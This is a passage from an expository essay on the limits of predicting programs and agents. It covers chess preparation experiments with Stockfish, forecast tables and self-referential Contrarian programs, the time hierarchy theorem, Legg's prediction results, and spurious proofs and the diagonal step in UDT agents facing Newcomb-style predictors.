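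With L = 100 and H = 1, about 370 positions guarantee half of v·P, and about two million guarantee 90 percent. At H = 5, 1.1 million positions guarantee half. These figures are upper limits, and often loose ones. For example, an entropy of 5 could mean 148 equally likely routes, which player 1 could memorise with at most 14,800 positions. The theorem is more useful for showing that unpredictable opponents take more memory to beat.

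The second theorem turns this around. Suppose player 2 has an equilibrium strategy that holds player 1 to a payoff of v. If player 2's games were predictable, player 1 could memorise a small set and do better than v, so the strategy would not have been an equilibrium. Player 2's play must therefore be random to some degree. For any advantage v′ between v + 0.01 and 1, the entropy of the positions where player 1 would first gain that advantage is at least

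(v′ − v − 0.01)·(ln(1/(λ₁L)) − 5).

The other player has to play more randomly when the penalty for memorising a position is smaller. Suppose v = 0.5, v′ = 0.9 and L = 100. With a penalty of 10^−5 per position, the entropy must be at least 0.74, which is about as random as a choice between two equally likely routes. With a penalty of 10^−9, it must be at least 4.3, which is equivalent to about 76 routes. Above roughly 7 × 10^−5, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which rules nothing out.

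Orton assumes that the slow policy always beats player 2's equilibrium strategy, which makes the theorem simpler to state. This is a strong assumption for chess, where good players often draw. Still, the result contrasts with the classical theory, in which a player with unlimited computation always has a best move in a game like chess and never needs to randomise. Without preparation, randomising would only make a player choose weaker moves more often.

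### Finding the positions worth memorising

If the opponent's policy is fixed and player 1 can run it, player 1 can compute a nearly optimal set of positions to memorise. A position that arises with probability below λ can't be worth its penalty, because memorising it and everything after it gains at most 1 when it arises. The probabilities of all positions after a given number of moves add up to at most 1, so at most 1/λ of them can have a probability of λ or more. Across all lengths from 0 to L, this leaves at most (L + 1)/λ positions to consider, or about 10 million for L = 100 and λ = 10^−5.

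The algorithm estimates the fast policy's results by playing sample games, then works backwards from the ends of this tree. Suppose a position arises with probability 0.02 and the fast policy would average 0.5 from there. Leaving the position out of the set contributes 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 to the expected result. If the slow policy's move leads to positions that contribute a total of 0.018, and λ is 0.001, memorising the position contributes 0.018 − 0.001 = 0.017, so player 1 should include it. If λ is 0.01, memorising it contributes 0.008, so player 1 should stop preparing there. Orton proves that with high probability the resulting set is within any chosen margin of the best one. The running time is proportional to 1/λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, and to the inverse square of the margin.

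When both players choose their sets, they are in effect playing another game. At each turn, a player decides whether to accept a penalty and keep using the slow policy or switch permanently to the fast one. The opponent sees the moves but not which policy produced them, so the game resembles poker. Orton shows that counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker, finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, but the bound is too large to be reassuring in practice. With 100 moves per game, two options per move and λ = 10^−5 for both players, its main term is about 5 × 10^29 before dividing by the square of the margin. Orton notes that the method may converge much sooner, but leaves speeding it up for particular games to later work.

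### The Stockfish experiments

Orton tested the fixed-opponent algorithm on chess. Both players' fast policy was Stockfish with 10 milliseconds per move, and the preparing player's slow policy was Stockfish with 50. The penalty was 10^−5 per position. To keep the computation manageable, Orton considered only Stockfish's two preferred moves in each position. Instead of playing the games out, the algorithm counted an advantage of four pawns as a win and anything less as a draw, so the results show how often preparation led to a decisive advantage.

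The fixed opponent chose between its two moves at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/r), where the score is Stockfish's, in hundredths of a pawn, and a larger r makes the choice more random. If one move is half a pawn better than the other, the opponent picks the worse one 0.7 percent of the time at r = 10, 38 percent at r = 100 and 49 percent at r = 1,000.

Preparation was most effective when r was small and the opponent nearly always played its preferred move. As r rose, preparation helped less and the best set to memorise grew larger. The trend reversed at about r = 100, or one pawn. Above that, the opponent lost more by playing bad moves than it gained by being hard to predict.

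White generally benefited more from preparing than Black did. Orton gives two reasons. White already has an advantage in chess, so Black doesn't always win even when it has 50 milliseconds per move and White has only 10. Black also moves second, so it has to memorise replies to more variations to prepare as deeply as White.

This is good evidence that a predictable chess program is vulnerable to someone who can run it beforehand. It is weaker evidence about play between two prepared opponents, since only one side prepared and the other never reacted. An opponent that chooses between two moves is also easier to prepare for than one with five reasonable moves. The randomness in the experiment was crude, because the opponent used the same r in every position. It might do better to vary its play where two moves are almost equally good and play the best move elsewhere.

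Orton also concludes that limiting a program's steps during a game does not limit the computation behind its moves. Suppose someone claims that a chess program using one second per move gets an average result of at least v against every other program that uses one second per move. Some of those programs contain tables of prepared moves, which take almost no time to look up, so the claim has to hold even against opponents whose designers spent years preparing.

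### Where tables fail

A table fails most simply when the opponent isn't in it. Suppose the designer of the agent for the example pool has listed only 90 percent of the programs the agent will meet, and the agent falls back on its 60 percent default for the rest. Its accuracy is then 0.9 × 98.7 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.8 percent, slightly worse than if it simulated every opponent without a table. An agent that looks in the table first and simulates only when it finds nothing would reach 98.4 percent. This agrees with Ginsberg's view that finding a stored plan is easy and the main difficulty is deciding what to do when there isn't one.

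Using the entry for the most similar program is risky. Changing `==` to `!=` in the last line of the trillion-pass loop switches its output between C and D. A player can also avoid the table by adding a pointless comment to a familiar program, unless the agent strips out comments before looking it up. Adding instructions that run but have no effect is harder to detect. Some programs are missing from the table because they are longer than any the designer could list, as in the limited predictor problem.

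A program may also be in the table without an answer because its run reached the limit T. With T at a million steps, this happens to 3.2 percent of the example pool. Simulating such a program from the beginning during the match is useless, since the agent would stop at step 90,000 and the designer's run has already passed that point. If the designer saved the state of the run, the agent can continue from step 1,000,000, but only about 4 percent of these programs finish within the next 90,000 steps, so the agent will usually need its default forecast anyway. The table should still record "unfinished" rather than the default forecast, so that the agent can tell a guess from a result and the designer can return to those programs later.

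Finally, the opponent's output may depend on the table. Copycat, for example, runs the agent and returns the agent's output. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the agent cooperates with any program that has no entry. When the designer runs Copycat to fill in its entry, the agent cooperates, so Copycat does too. The designer then records that Copycat plays C and that the best reply is D. In the match, the agent looks this up and defects, Copycat does the same, and both get 1. The designer's run accurately showed how Copycat plays against the agent without the entry, but adding the entry changed the agent's move and therefore Copycat's.

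If the designer runs Copycat again with the new table, it returns D, and the best reply to D is also D. The forecast is correct from then on, but the agent still gets 1, and it would have got 3 if the designer had left the entry blank. For some other programs, such as one that looks up its own entry and does the opposite, no forecast in the table can be correct.

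## Programs that work out the forecast and do the opposite

A program that looks up its own entry and does the opposite needs access to the agent's table. It can manage without the table if it contains the code that the designer used to fill it in. Suppose this code runs each program for at most T steps and forecasts C if the run doesn't finish:

```
T = 1_000_000

def forecast(program):
    finished, output = run(program, max_steps=T)
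    return output if finished else "C"

def Contrarian():
    return "D" if forecast(Contrarian) == "C" else "C"
```

Contrarian has to pass its own source code to `forecast`. It can do this by storing a template of its text with one gap in it, and filling the gap with the template. It can't quote its whole text directly, because the quotation would have to include another copy of itself, and so on without end. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a trick of this kind works for any program that needs its own code.

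As before, simulating one step takes ten steps. To fill in Contrarian's table entry, the designer runs Contrarian, which starts simulating a copy of itself. The designer's run stops after a million steps, when the inner run has only reached step 100,000 and the run inside it has reached step 10,000, so the table gets the default forecast, C. But Contrarian always finishes if nobody interrupts it, because the run it starts also has a limit. After about ten million steps, the inner run reaches that limit, `forecast` returns the default, C, and Contrarian returns D.

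A different default doesn't help, since a default of D would make the corresponding Contrarian return C. If the designer raises T to 20 million, the original Contrarian finishes in time and the table correctly records D. But a Contrarian built from the new code takes about 200 million steps and makes the new forecast wrong. The designer could also replace simulation with proof search or a language model, but then a program can run that method on itself and do the opposite. Any deterministic method that a program can run and that always answers C or D is wrong about at least one program. A method can avoid all errors only by sometimes giving no answer, as a table does when it records "unfinished".

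### Long code, long runs and copies of the forecaster

The four programs below differ in code length, running time, and whether they contain the forecaster. Comparing them can show whether being large in any of these ways lets a program escape prediction. Obliging is Contrarian without the reversal, so it returns whatever `forecast(Obliging)` returns.

| Program | Code | Running time | Contains the forecaster | Forecast |
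|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million characters of comments, then `return "C"` | long | short | no | right |
| The trillion-pass loop that adds even numbers | short | long | no | right, because the default happens to be C |
| Obliging | short | long | yes | right |
| Contrarian | short | long | yes | wrong |

Long code is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to work out its forecast and do the opposite. Contrarian is only a few lines longer than the forecaster, and the size of the table doesn't matter because Contrarian recomputes only one entry.

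A long running time is necessary but not sufficient if the forecaster works by simulation. It is necessary because the simulation would reveal the output of any program that finished within T steps. It isn't sufficient because a wrong forecast can still be corrected by a proof. A default of D would give the wrong forecast for the trillion-pass loop, but the short proof about even numbers would correct it.

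The argument needs a program that can compute the forecast of its own behavior and then does the opposite. Any program with the same outputs as the forecaster can be used to compute the forecast, so an exact copy isn't necessary. Obliging can also compute its forecast, but it then acts as predicted, so the forecast is correct whichever default the designer chooses.

### The time hierarchy theorem

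Each Contrarian defeats one forecaster, but the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, gives a single problem that no method can solve within a certain time limit. *Diagonalization*, a draft textbook chapter by Arora and Barak (2006), states the theorem for two running times, f(n) and g(n), where n is the length of the question and a machine can compute each function within the time it allows. If f(n) log f(n) becomes negligible compared with g(n) as n grows, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in time proportional to g(n) but not in time proportional to f(n).

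Arora and Barak prove the case f(n) = n and g(n) = n^1.5. Their machine takes a program x of length n and runs x on its own text for n^1.4 steps. If x outputs 0 or 1 in that time, the machine outputs the other digit. If the run doesn't finish, the machine outputs 0.

Suppose some program M gave the same answers as this machine, but in at most cn steps. Simulating M would take at most kn log n steps for some constant k, which is less than the machine's limit of n^1.4 steps once n is large enough. Adding useless instructions can make M's text that long. The machine then finishes simulating the padded M on M's own text and outputs the opposite of M's answer, which contradicts the assumption that they give the same answers.

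Contrarian returned the opposite of a default because its simulation ran out of time. Arora and Barak's machine has more time than the programs it contradicts, so it finishes the simulation the proof relies on, and the proof doesn't use the machine's default.

The padding can be very long. If k is 100 and the logarithm is to base 2, n must be about 440 million before n^1.4 exceeds kn log n. The theorem therefore gives little information about programs of ordinary length.

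*A Different Proof of the Time Hierarchy Theorem* (Salamon and Wehar, 2026) traces how the gap between the two running times narrowed. For f(n) = n², the 1965 version of the theorem requires g(n) to grow faster than n⁴. In 1966, Hennie and Stearns published a faster simulation that reduced this to slightly more than n² log n, and in 1982 Martin Fürer removed the logarithm for machines with a fixed number of tapes.

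In their proof, Salamon and Wehar number all programs that take no input and look for the first one that halts after at least n steps but no more than t(n). They show that, on the two-tape machines they study, no method can find this program's number in a time that becomes negligible compared with t(n) as n grows. They assume that a faster method exists and derive a contradiction, that the number is sometimes smaller than itself. They acknowledge that their theorem is no real improvement on the classical one.

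*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies the 1965 argument to decision-makers with a deadline. Each answers yes or no to a question, and silence after T steps counts as no. A forecaster can always find the answer by running the decision-maker until the deadline. Lloyd argues that no general method can always find it within T steps, because a decision-maker could then use the method on itself and reverse the result in time. For the agent in the earlier examples, this means that no faster method can replace simulation for every opponent.

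Lloyd also concludes that predicting someone's decision takes, on average, at least as much computation as making it. That goes further than the theorem, which shows only that a general method must sometimes take longer. The proof about even numbers is far shorter than the run it predicts. In Lloyd's own example, he used to study the menu of a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time before choosing the same half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew all along what he would order.

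### Why every single program is predictable

Any program that takes no input and returns C or D has a correct one-line forecaster. For Contrarian with a default of C, it is `return "D"`. More generally, a correct table of forecasts exists for any finite list of such programs. But no single forecaster can always answer and be right about all programs.

Someone who reads Contrarian's code can see that its inner run will reach the limit, so `forecast` will return C and Contrarian will return D. The designer can then correct the table entry by hand, and Contrarian will still return D because it recomputes the old forecast instead of reading the table. A correction wouldn't work for a program that looks up its own entry in the table and does the opposite. The designer can forecast such a program correctly only by keeping the forecast where the program can't read it.

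A deadline also makes a correct forecaster possible. Suppose every opponent must answer within N steps and the rules count a missing answer as D. A forecaster with somewhat more than 10N steps can run any opponent up to the deadline, so it is always right. An opponent can include this forecaster in its own code, but if it waits for the result, it misses the deadline and its answer counts as D, as the forecaster predicts.

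### Learning from the record

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that learning from repeated mistakes about an opponent doesn't solve the forecaster's problem. His forecasters see the first n digits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and forecast the next. They have no time limit, but they must always answer. A forecaster learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

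For any such forecaster, Legg constructs a sequence on which every forecast is wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what the forecaster predicts after seeing the digits before it. For example, if a forecaster picks the more common digit so far, or 0 in a tie, the sequence that defeats it is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A second forecaster, which starts with 1 and then always picks the opposite of the last digit, predicts this whole sequence correctly. The sequence that defeats the second forecaster is 0, 0, 0 and so on, which the first forecaster predicts without a mistake.

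Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or a forecaster by the length of the shortest program for it. The construction adds a fixed number of bits, c, to the forecaster's program, so a forecaster of complexity k fails on some sequence of complexity at most k + c. A forecaster that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have complexity of at least about n − c. Legg describes one that comes close to this limit. For n = 1,000, it needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant, but it runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits in parallel, which no computer could do.

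A simple forecaster can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always forecasts 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however irregular its first billion digits are. The theorem only rules out simple forecasters that learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

Even a designer who had a powerful forecaster might be unable to verify it. Legg proves that for any consistent formal system, once n is large enough, the system can't prove of any particular forecaster that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program containing only some fixed code and the number n could search for such a proof and output the forecaster. That program would be a short description of the forecaster, which contradicts the fact that any such forecaster must have complexity of at least about n. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices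 of formal system and machine, the limit is around n = 1,000.

Random forecasts don't avoid the problem. The program that generates the sequence can estimate how likely the forecaster is to pick each digit and then output the less likely one, which keeps the forecaster's accuracy at about one half.

The opponent needs little extra time for any of this, because reversing a digit takes almost no computation. But a forecaster with far more time than the opponent can learn its sequence. Legg gives one fixed forecaster that learns every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, appears within 2^n steps. It runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one whose output matches the record. At n = 20, this takes about 4.4 trillion steps for a single digit.

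*Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a forecaster universally reliable if it converges to the correct forecasts on all computable patterns. Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s meets this standard, and Legg's theorem doesn't apply to it because no program can compute its forecasts.

### How an agent can be misled by knowing itself

An agent can also use a reversal to guard against spurious proofs that can make it undervalue an action. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out when spurious proofs have this effect on an agent with a provability oracle.

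Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10. For each action, it asks the oracle about the possible payoffs in a fixed order and uses the first provable one. For the $5, it first asks whether the payoff is 5, and for the $10, it first asks whether the payoff is 0.

If the formal system could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, it could also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", because the premise would be provably false. The agent would find this payoff first, compare 0 with 5 and take the $5. So if "the agent doesn't take the $10" is provable, it is true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5, even though every theorem it used is true.

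An agent without an oracle could have the same problem by accident. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a forum post from 2012, considers a world program that runs a long calculation before returning the 10. The natural proof that an action yields 10 has to follow this calculation, but a spurious proof in favour of the 5 can ignore it. An agent that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof and stop.

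### The diagonal step

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* addresses the problem by adding a step before the agent compares any payoffs. If the formal system proves that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent immediately takes it. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe" and credited the idea jointly to himself and Vladimir Nesov, who said he had worked out the rule earlier that year.

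In Newcomb's problem, suppose the system proved both that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that it yields $42. Together, the two theorems would imply that the agent doesn't one-box. The new instruction would then make the agent one-box, so the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove the second payoff, and the agent compares the correct values and takes one box.

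If the system is sound, the instruction never runs. Its presence is enough to ensure that no proof of the forecast exists, whereas Contrarian makes a forecast wrong by acting against it.

Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, gives a version that works without an oracle and calls it the diagonal step:

```
def A():
    for theorem in theorems(steps=M):      # the diagonal step
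        if theorem == "A() != 1": return 1
        if theorem == "A() != 2": return 2
    value = {}
    for theorem in theorems(steps=N):
        if theorem is "if A()=a then U()=u" and a not in value:
            value[a] = u
    return the a with the largest value[a]
```

The function `theorems` goes through proofs in order of length. Two natural proofs show that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and that two-boxing yields $1,000. Let L be the length of the longer proof, and let N be the number of steps the agent needs to go through all proofs of length up to L.

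Suppose L is 300 symbols. If "if A()=1 then U()=0" also had a proof of at most 300 symbols, combining it with the natural proof would show that A()=1 implies U() is both 0 and 1,000,000, so A() can't be 1. The combined proof has 2L symbols plus a few more to derive the contradiction, perhaps 640. M is therefore the number of steps needed to go through all proofs of up to 640 symbols. If the combined proof existed, the agent would find it during the first M steps and return 1, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A sound system can't prove a false statement, so no spurious proof of up to 300 symbols exists. The agent finds both natural proofs within N steps and takes one box.

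This protection takes a lot of computation. With blind enumeration, doubling the length of the proofs squares the number of candidates, so M is at least roughly N². If N were a million, M would be over a trillion.

The designer must also know L in advance. The commenter endoself pointed out that the limits are part of the agent's code, so raising them could lengthen the proofs about the agent and therefore increase L. Nesov agreed that this was possible in general. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the natural proofs there don't depend on A's code.

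The 2023 post *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* describes an agent that doesn't need to know L. For each action, the agent searches proofs in order of length until it finds a payoff. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action immediately. No proof that the agent avoids an action can therefore be shorter than the first proof of that action's payoff, which rules out spurious payoffs derived from such a proof. The guarantee is weaker than Nesov's, because a spurious proof that reaches its conclusion some other way could still come first and end the search before the agent finds the contradiction. The post suggests searching somewhat further for such contradictions. A note added later acknowledges that the idea already existed.

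Benson-Tilsen's agents need a safeguard of this kind to guarantee the best action. They check the highest possible payoff first for every action, which has the same effect as the diagonal step. He still finds the method unsatisfying because the agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself. It is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the instruction. The method also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities, because a rule of taking any action that has probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

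Nesov's step blocks proofs of "A()=C" but can leave "if A()=C then the opponent plays C" provable. Two agents need the second kind of statement to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Nesov also suggested using the step against other programs' forecasts, including in Agent Simulates Predictor, if the agent has enough computation to work out what those programs would conclude. Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents. Nesov replied that he was collecting uses of one trick and had not proposed a complete decision procedure.

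### Two programs that predict each other

In *Diagonalization*, a forum post that builds on Nesov's, Habryka (2025) considers a larger agent that can predict everything a smaller one will do using little computation. He argues that two agents can't predict each other, because that would lead to an infinite regress.

Two programs can both forecast each other correctly. For example, two very simple programs could each forecast, without examining the other, that it will play C, and then play C themselves. Programs can also reach correct forecasts by examining each other. Two ε-grounded Fair Bots do this by simulation, and two of the proof-searching programs from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* each prove that the other will cooperate.

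Two deterministic programs, such as two Copycats, cannot both predict each other by complete simulation, because each would have to run longer than the other. Fair Bots avoid this regress because each run uses fresh random numbers, so the simulated opponent can stop earlier than the real one.

Whether two correct forecasts are possible at all depends on what the programs do with them:

| Agent | Opponent | Moves if both forecasts are right |
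|---|---|---|
| Always plays C | Always plays C | C, C |
| Copies its forecast | Copies its forecast | C, C or D, D |
| Does the opposite | Does the opposite | C, D or D, C |
| Copies its forecast | Does the opposite | none |

Only the last pair has no consistent outcome, because the agent's move would have to equal the opponent's and the opponent's would have to differ from the agent's. Habryka's argument therefore requires one program that does the opposite of its forecast and another that matches its forecast. Two programs that both do the opposite can predict each other correctly, like two drivers in Chicken when both know which of them will swerve.

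The last pair describes a game in which one player wins if the moves match and the other wins if they differ. If both choose at random, each can forecast the other's probabilities correctly, but not its moves.

Habryka's larger agent can work out what the smaller agent expects and do something else, making the forecast wrong. But this isn't always in its interest. In the trust game, Alice hands over her money only if she expects Bobble to cooperate, so if Bobble made itself impossible to predict, it would lose its $25,000.

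## Programs too long to reason about in time

An agent can also be unpredictable without meaning to be, simply because it takes too long to decide. In March 2012 Slepnev built a version of Newcomb's problem around this, giving much of the credit to Wei Dai. In his limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent's code for N steps. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes that it will take both boxes:

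```
def U():
    finished, output = run(A, max_steps=N)
    forecast = output if finished else 2
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    return opaque if A() == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The payoff now depends on when the agent answers as well as on what it answers:

| | Finishes within N steps | Takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | $1,000 | $1,000 |

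A program that consists only of `return 1` gets the million, but Slepnev's question is about a general-purpose agent, which receives U's source code, works out what to do, and would cope equally well with a different world program. A commenter asked whether a low N would make every such agent fail, since the agent needs time just to read the problem. Slepnev agreed to assume that N is above some lower bound. He had expected to write an agent that succeeds for every N above such a bound, but then found an obstacle that comes from the digits of N and doesn't go away as N grows.

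### Kolmogorov complexity and random numbers

The Kolmogorov complexity of a number is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Legg used this measure for sequences and forecasters. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a program in the new language can include an interpreter for the old one. The number 10^999,999 has a million digits but a low complexity, because the short program `10**999999` outputs it.

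A number is algorithmically random if no program that outputs it is much shorter than the number written in binary. Nearly all numbers are random in this sense. There are 2^99 numbers with exactly 100 binary digits, but only 2^90 − 1 programs of fewer than 90 bits, and each program outputs at most one number. So fewer than one in 512 of the 100-bit numbers has a program that short.

Whether a number is random in this sense depends only on the number, not on how it was chosen. Tossing a coin for each digit could produce a hundred ones in a row, though this is very unlikely, and that number would not be random because a short program can print it. Once numbers are long enough, it is also impossible to prove that any particular one is random, for much the same reason that no formal system can verify Legg's most powerful forecasters.

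Solomonoff's form of prediction, as *predictability and randomness* describes it, gives a sequence a high probability if its beginning has short or numerous encodings. An agent that guessed a predictor's limit this way would give 10^30 much more weight than a typical number of about the same size, because 10^30 has a shorter encoding.

### Why the agent finishes too late

Suppose N is large and algorithmically random, and the agent searches for proofs by listing all strings in order of length. Slepnev's argument then runs as follows, with logarithms to base 2:

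1. Because N is random, writing it down takes about log N bits.
2. The world program contains the predictor, and the predictor's code has to specify N, so the world program is longer than log N bits.
3. A proof about the world program has to quote it, so the proof is also longer than log N bits.
4. There are about N strings of up to log N bits, and the agent has to go through them all before it reaches the proof, which takes more than N steps.
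5. The predictor stops the simulation after N steps and leaves the opaque box empty.

Let N be a random 100-bit number, between 6.3 × 10^29 and 1.3 × 10^30. There are 2^100 − 1 strings of fewer than 100 bits, which is at least as many as N. So even if the agent used only one step per string and the rest of the proof took no space, the predictor's N steps would run out before the agent reached the first string long enough to contain N. If the rest of the proof takes 1,000 bits, the agent has to go through about 10^331 strings, which takes at least about 10^301 times as many steps as the predictor has. By the time the agent finds the proof, the best it can do is take both boxes for $1,000.

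A larger random N doesn't help the agent. Each extra bit doubles both the predictor's time limit and the number of strings to search, so the agent is late by the same factor as before. If N appears on three separate lines of the proof, each extra bit multiplies the search by eight, and the agent falls further behind.

### Testing the argument

Although most numbers are random, the ones programmers write usually aren't. A programmer might choose 10^30, which also has 100 bits but takes only six characters to write, `10**30`. But the agent would still need about 10^301 steps to search for the other 1,000 bits of the proof, and N is only 10^30. To give the agent enough time, N must have a short definition and also be enormous. One commenter suggested 3^^^3, which in Donald Knuth's arrow notation is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes.

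The world program takes no input, so it has to contain N. If the predictor read its limit from a clock or some other device, a complete world program would have to include the device. The predictor could instead compute N, for example as the number of steps some short program takes to halt, but then N would have a short definition and wouldn't be random.

A proof of "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000" has to specify U, so without abbreviations it is at least as long as U's code, and it can be much longer. One way to prove what the predictor's simulation returns is to write out every stage of the run. According to *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a Turing machine's tape can take about N symbols to write down after N steps, so a record of the whole run could take around N² symbols, or 10^60 for a 100-bit N. The proof stays short only if it uses a general argument about the agent's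 loops, like the proof about even numbers.

The premise about exhaustive search is the weakest. The agent already has U's source code, so it doesn't need to guess the digits of N. It can add one symbol to its alphabet that stands for U's text, search for proofs that use this symbol, and replace the symbol with that text before checking each candidate. If the rest of the proof takes k bits, there are about 2^k candidates to check, however many digits N has. A longer N makes each check only modestly slower. If N is random and has many more than k bits, the agent therefore has enough time, so Slepnev's argument doesn't apply to an agent that searches this way.

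Universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, can do the copying without a special symbol. Schmidhuber calls it an asymptotically fastest way of solving a single task. In phase i, it runs every program p for up to 2^i·P(p) steps, where P(p) is a probability the designer assigns to p in advance, typically 2^−l for a program of l bits. A short program can read U's source code and print a long proof that quotes it. If such a program has l bits, and running it and checking its proof take t steps in total, the whole search takes fewer than 4t·2^l steps.

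For t = 10,000 and l = 60, the search takes about 5 × 10^22 steps, which is well within a 100-bit limit. But a 60-bit program is less than eight characters long. At l = 200, the search takes about 6 × 10^64 steps and the agent is late again, although a random 300-bit N would give it enough time. With a 100-bit limit, the program could be at most about 83 bits long. Copying the source code therefore disproves the claim that every large random N is out of reach, but it probably wouldn't let the agent finish in time in the 100-bit example.

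The designer can also do the search in advance. One theorem can cover the problem for every N above some bound R, if it treats N as a variable and assumes that the agent stops within R steps. Its proof doesn't get longer when N has more digits. During the game, the agent only has to recognise the world program and check that N is greater than R, which takes little more time than reading the code. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI(t,l) similarly examines all proofs up to a chosen length before it interacts with its environment, and this preparation accounts for almost all of its computation. But a stored theorem is useful only for problems that the designer anticipated, and the agent might not recognise a predictor whose code someone had rewritten.

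Even with copying, the search can succeed only if there is a short proof that the predictor's simulation finishes, which means proving that the agent itself stops within N steps. This is easy if the agent has a preset limit on proof length, as in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, because the limit is in its code and each string takes a bounded number of steps to check. It is harder if the agent searches until it finds something, because its code doesn't specify when that will be.

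### The agent with a halting oracle

Slepnev showed that the agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* solves the limited predictor problem even when N is random, as long as N is high enough. The agent's oracle answers whether a given program halts, so to find out whether a statement has a proof, the agent asks about a program that lists all proofs and halts when it reaches one of that statement. With the payoffs that are possible here, the agent could work like this:

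```
def A():
    for a in (1, 2):
        if provable("A() != a"):               # the diagonal step
            return a
    value = {}
    for a in (1, 2):
        for u in (0, 1000, 1000000, 1001000):
            if provable("if A()=a then U()=u"):
                value[a] = u
    return the a with the largest value[a]
```

The agent asks the oracle at most ten questions. If each answer counts as one step, the agent spends nearly all its time writing out the questions, perhaps 20,000 steps in total. The predictor also needs access to the oracle to simulate the agent's calls.

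In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, both payoffs follow from U's code alone. Here the formal system also has to prove a bound on A's running time. That is easy because A's two loops make a fixed number of oracle queries and all the searching happens inside the oracle. If N is above the bound, the system can prove that the predictor's simulation finishes, and therefore that the forecast equals A(), one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. The diagonal step rules out a proof of any other payoff, so the agent one-boxes and gets the million. If N is too small for the agent even to write its first query, the system can prove that too, and the agent takes both boxes.

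The hundred random bits of N make the proofs longer, but the oracle answers immediately regardless of their length. Slepnev's obstacle therefore comes entirely from the time the search takes, not from the agent's rule for choosing an action. But the result doesn't help an agent without an oracle, because counting each answer as one step leaves out the search time that made the ordinary agent late.

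### The agent that reasons about its own running time

Slepnev's other solution needs no oracle, but it works only if N is huge and has a short definition. Instead of first proving how long it will run, the agent includes a limit on its running time as an assumption in the theorems it looks for:

```
def A():
    for L in 1, 2, 3, ...:
        value = {}
        for theorem in theorems(max_length=L):
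            if theorem is "if A()=a and runtime(A)<g(L) then U()=u" \
                    and a not in value:
                value[a] = u
        if value has an entry for every action:
            break
    for theorem in theorems(max_length=f(L)):      # the diagonal step
        if theorem is "if runtime(A)<g(L) then A() != a":
            return a
    return the a with the largest value[a]
```

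The function f grows quickly, for example f(L) = 10^L. The value g(L) is an upper bound on A's total running time, including the second search, if the first search ends at proof length L. The designer can calculate this bound by counting loops. Since g describes the program that contains it, writing the program takes some care, as it did when Contrarian needed its own source code.

Suppose N is greater than g(L), and assume that A()=1 and A runs for fewer than g(L) steps. Then A finishes within N steps, so the predictor's simulation finishes, the forecast is 1 and U returns $1,000,000. The same reasoning with A()=2 gives $1,000. Both proofs are short because they assume a bound on A's running time instead of deriving it. When A finds them at length L, it stops the first search, and its code guarantees that it finishes within g(L) steps. The assumption about running time is therefore true,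 and A one-boxes in time.

The second search protects the agent against spurious proofs. Nesov's version of the diagonal step required the designer to know in advance how long the natural proofs would be, whereas this agent sets the limit after it has found a first proof for each action. If it found a spurious proof that one-boxing yields nothing, that proof would have to quote U's code, so the natural proof is unlikely to be exponentially longer. The second search would then be long enough to combine the two proofs, and the diagonal step would rule out the spurious one, as in Nesov's version. The protection fails in problems where the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the natural ones. Slepnev suspected that someone could construct such problems, but he hadn't found any.

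The second search is also what makes g so large. With an alphabet of thirty symbols, there are about 30^(10^L) strings of up to 10^L symbols, so g is doubly exponential. If the natural proofs take 1,000 symbols, g(1,000) is about 10^(1.5 × 10^1000). Towers of powers are evaluated from the right, and some possible definitions of N compare with this number as follows:

| Definition of N | Characters | Greater than g(1,000)? |
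|---|---|---|
| `10**30` | 6 | no |
| `10**10**100` | 11 | no |
| `10**10**10**4` | 13 | yes |

Slepnev says that N has to be written with triple exponentials or some more compact notation. A random N is never large enough for this agent, because the proof has to quote every digit of N. L is therefore at least the number of digits in N, and g(L) is far greater than any number with L digits.

A slower-growing f would make these numbers much smaller. Slepnev had used the same f in an earlier agent without the running-time assumption, and a commenter asked why it had to grow so fast when L + 1 might be enough. Slepnev replied that L + 1 should work in practice, and that he had chosen a fast-growing f mainly for reassurance and to make the agent easier to analyse. With f(L) = 3L, g(1,000) would be roughly 10^4431, and `10**5000` would be a large enough N. But the agent would lose its protection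 whenever the natural proof was more than about twice as long as a spurious one.

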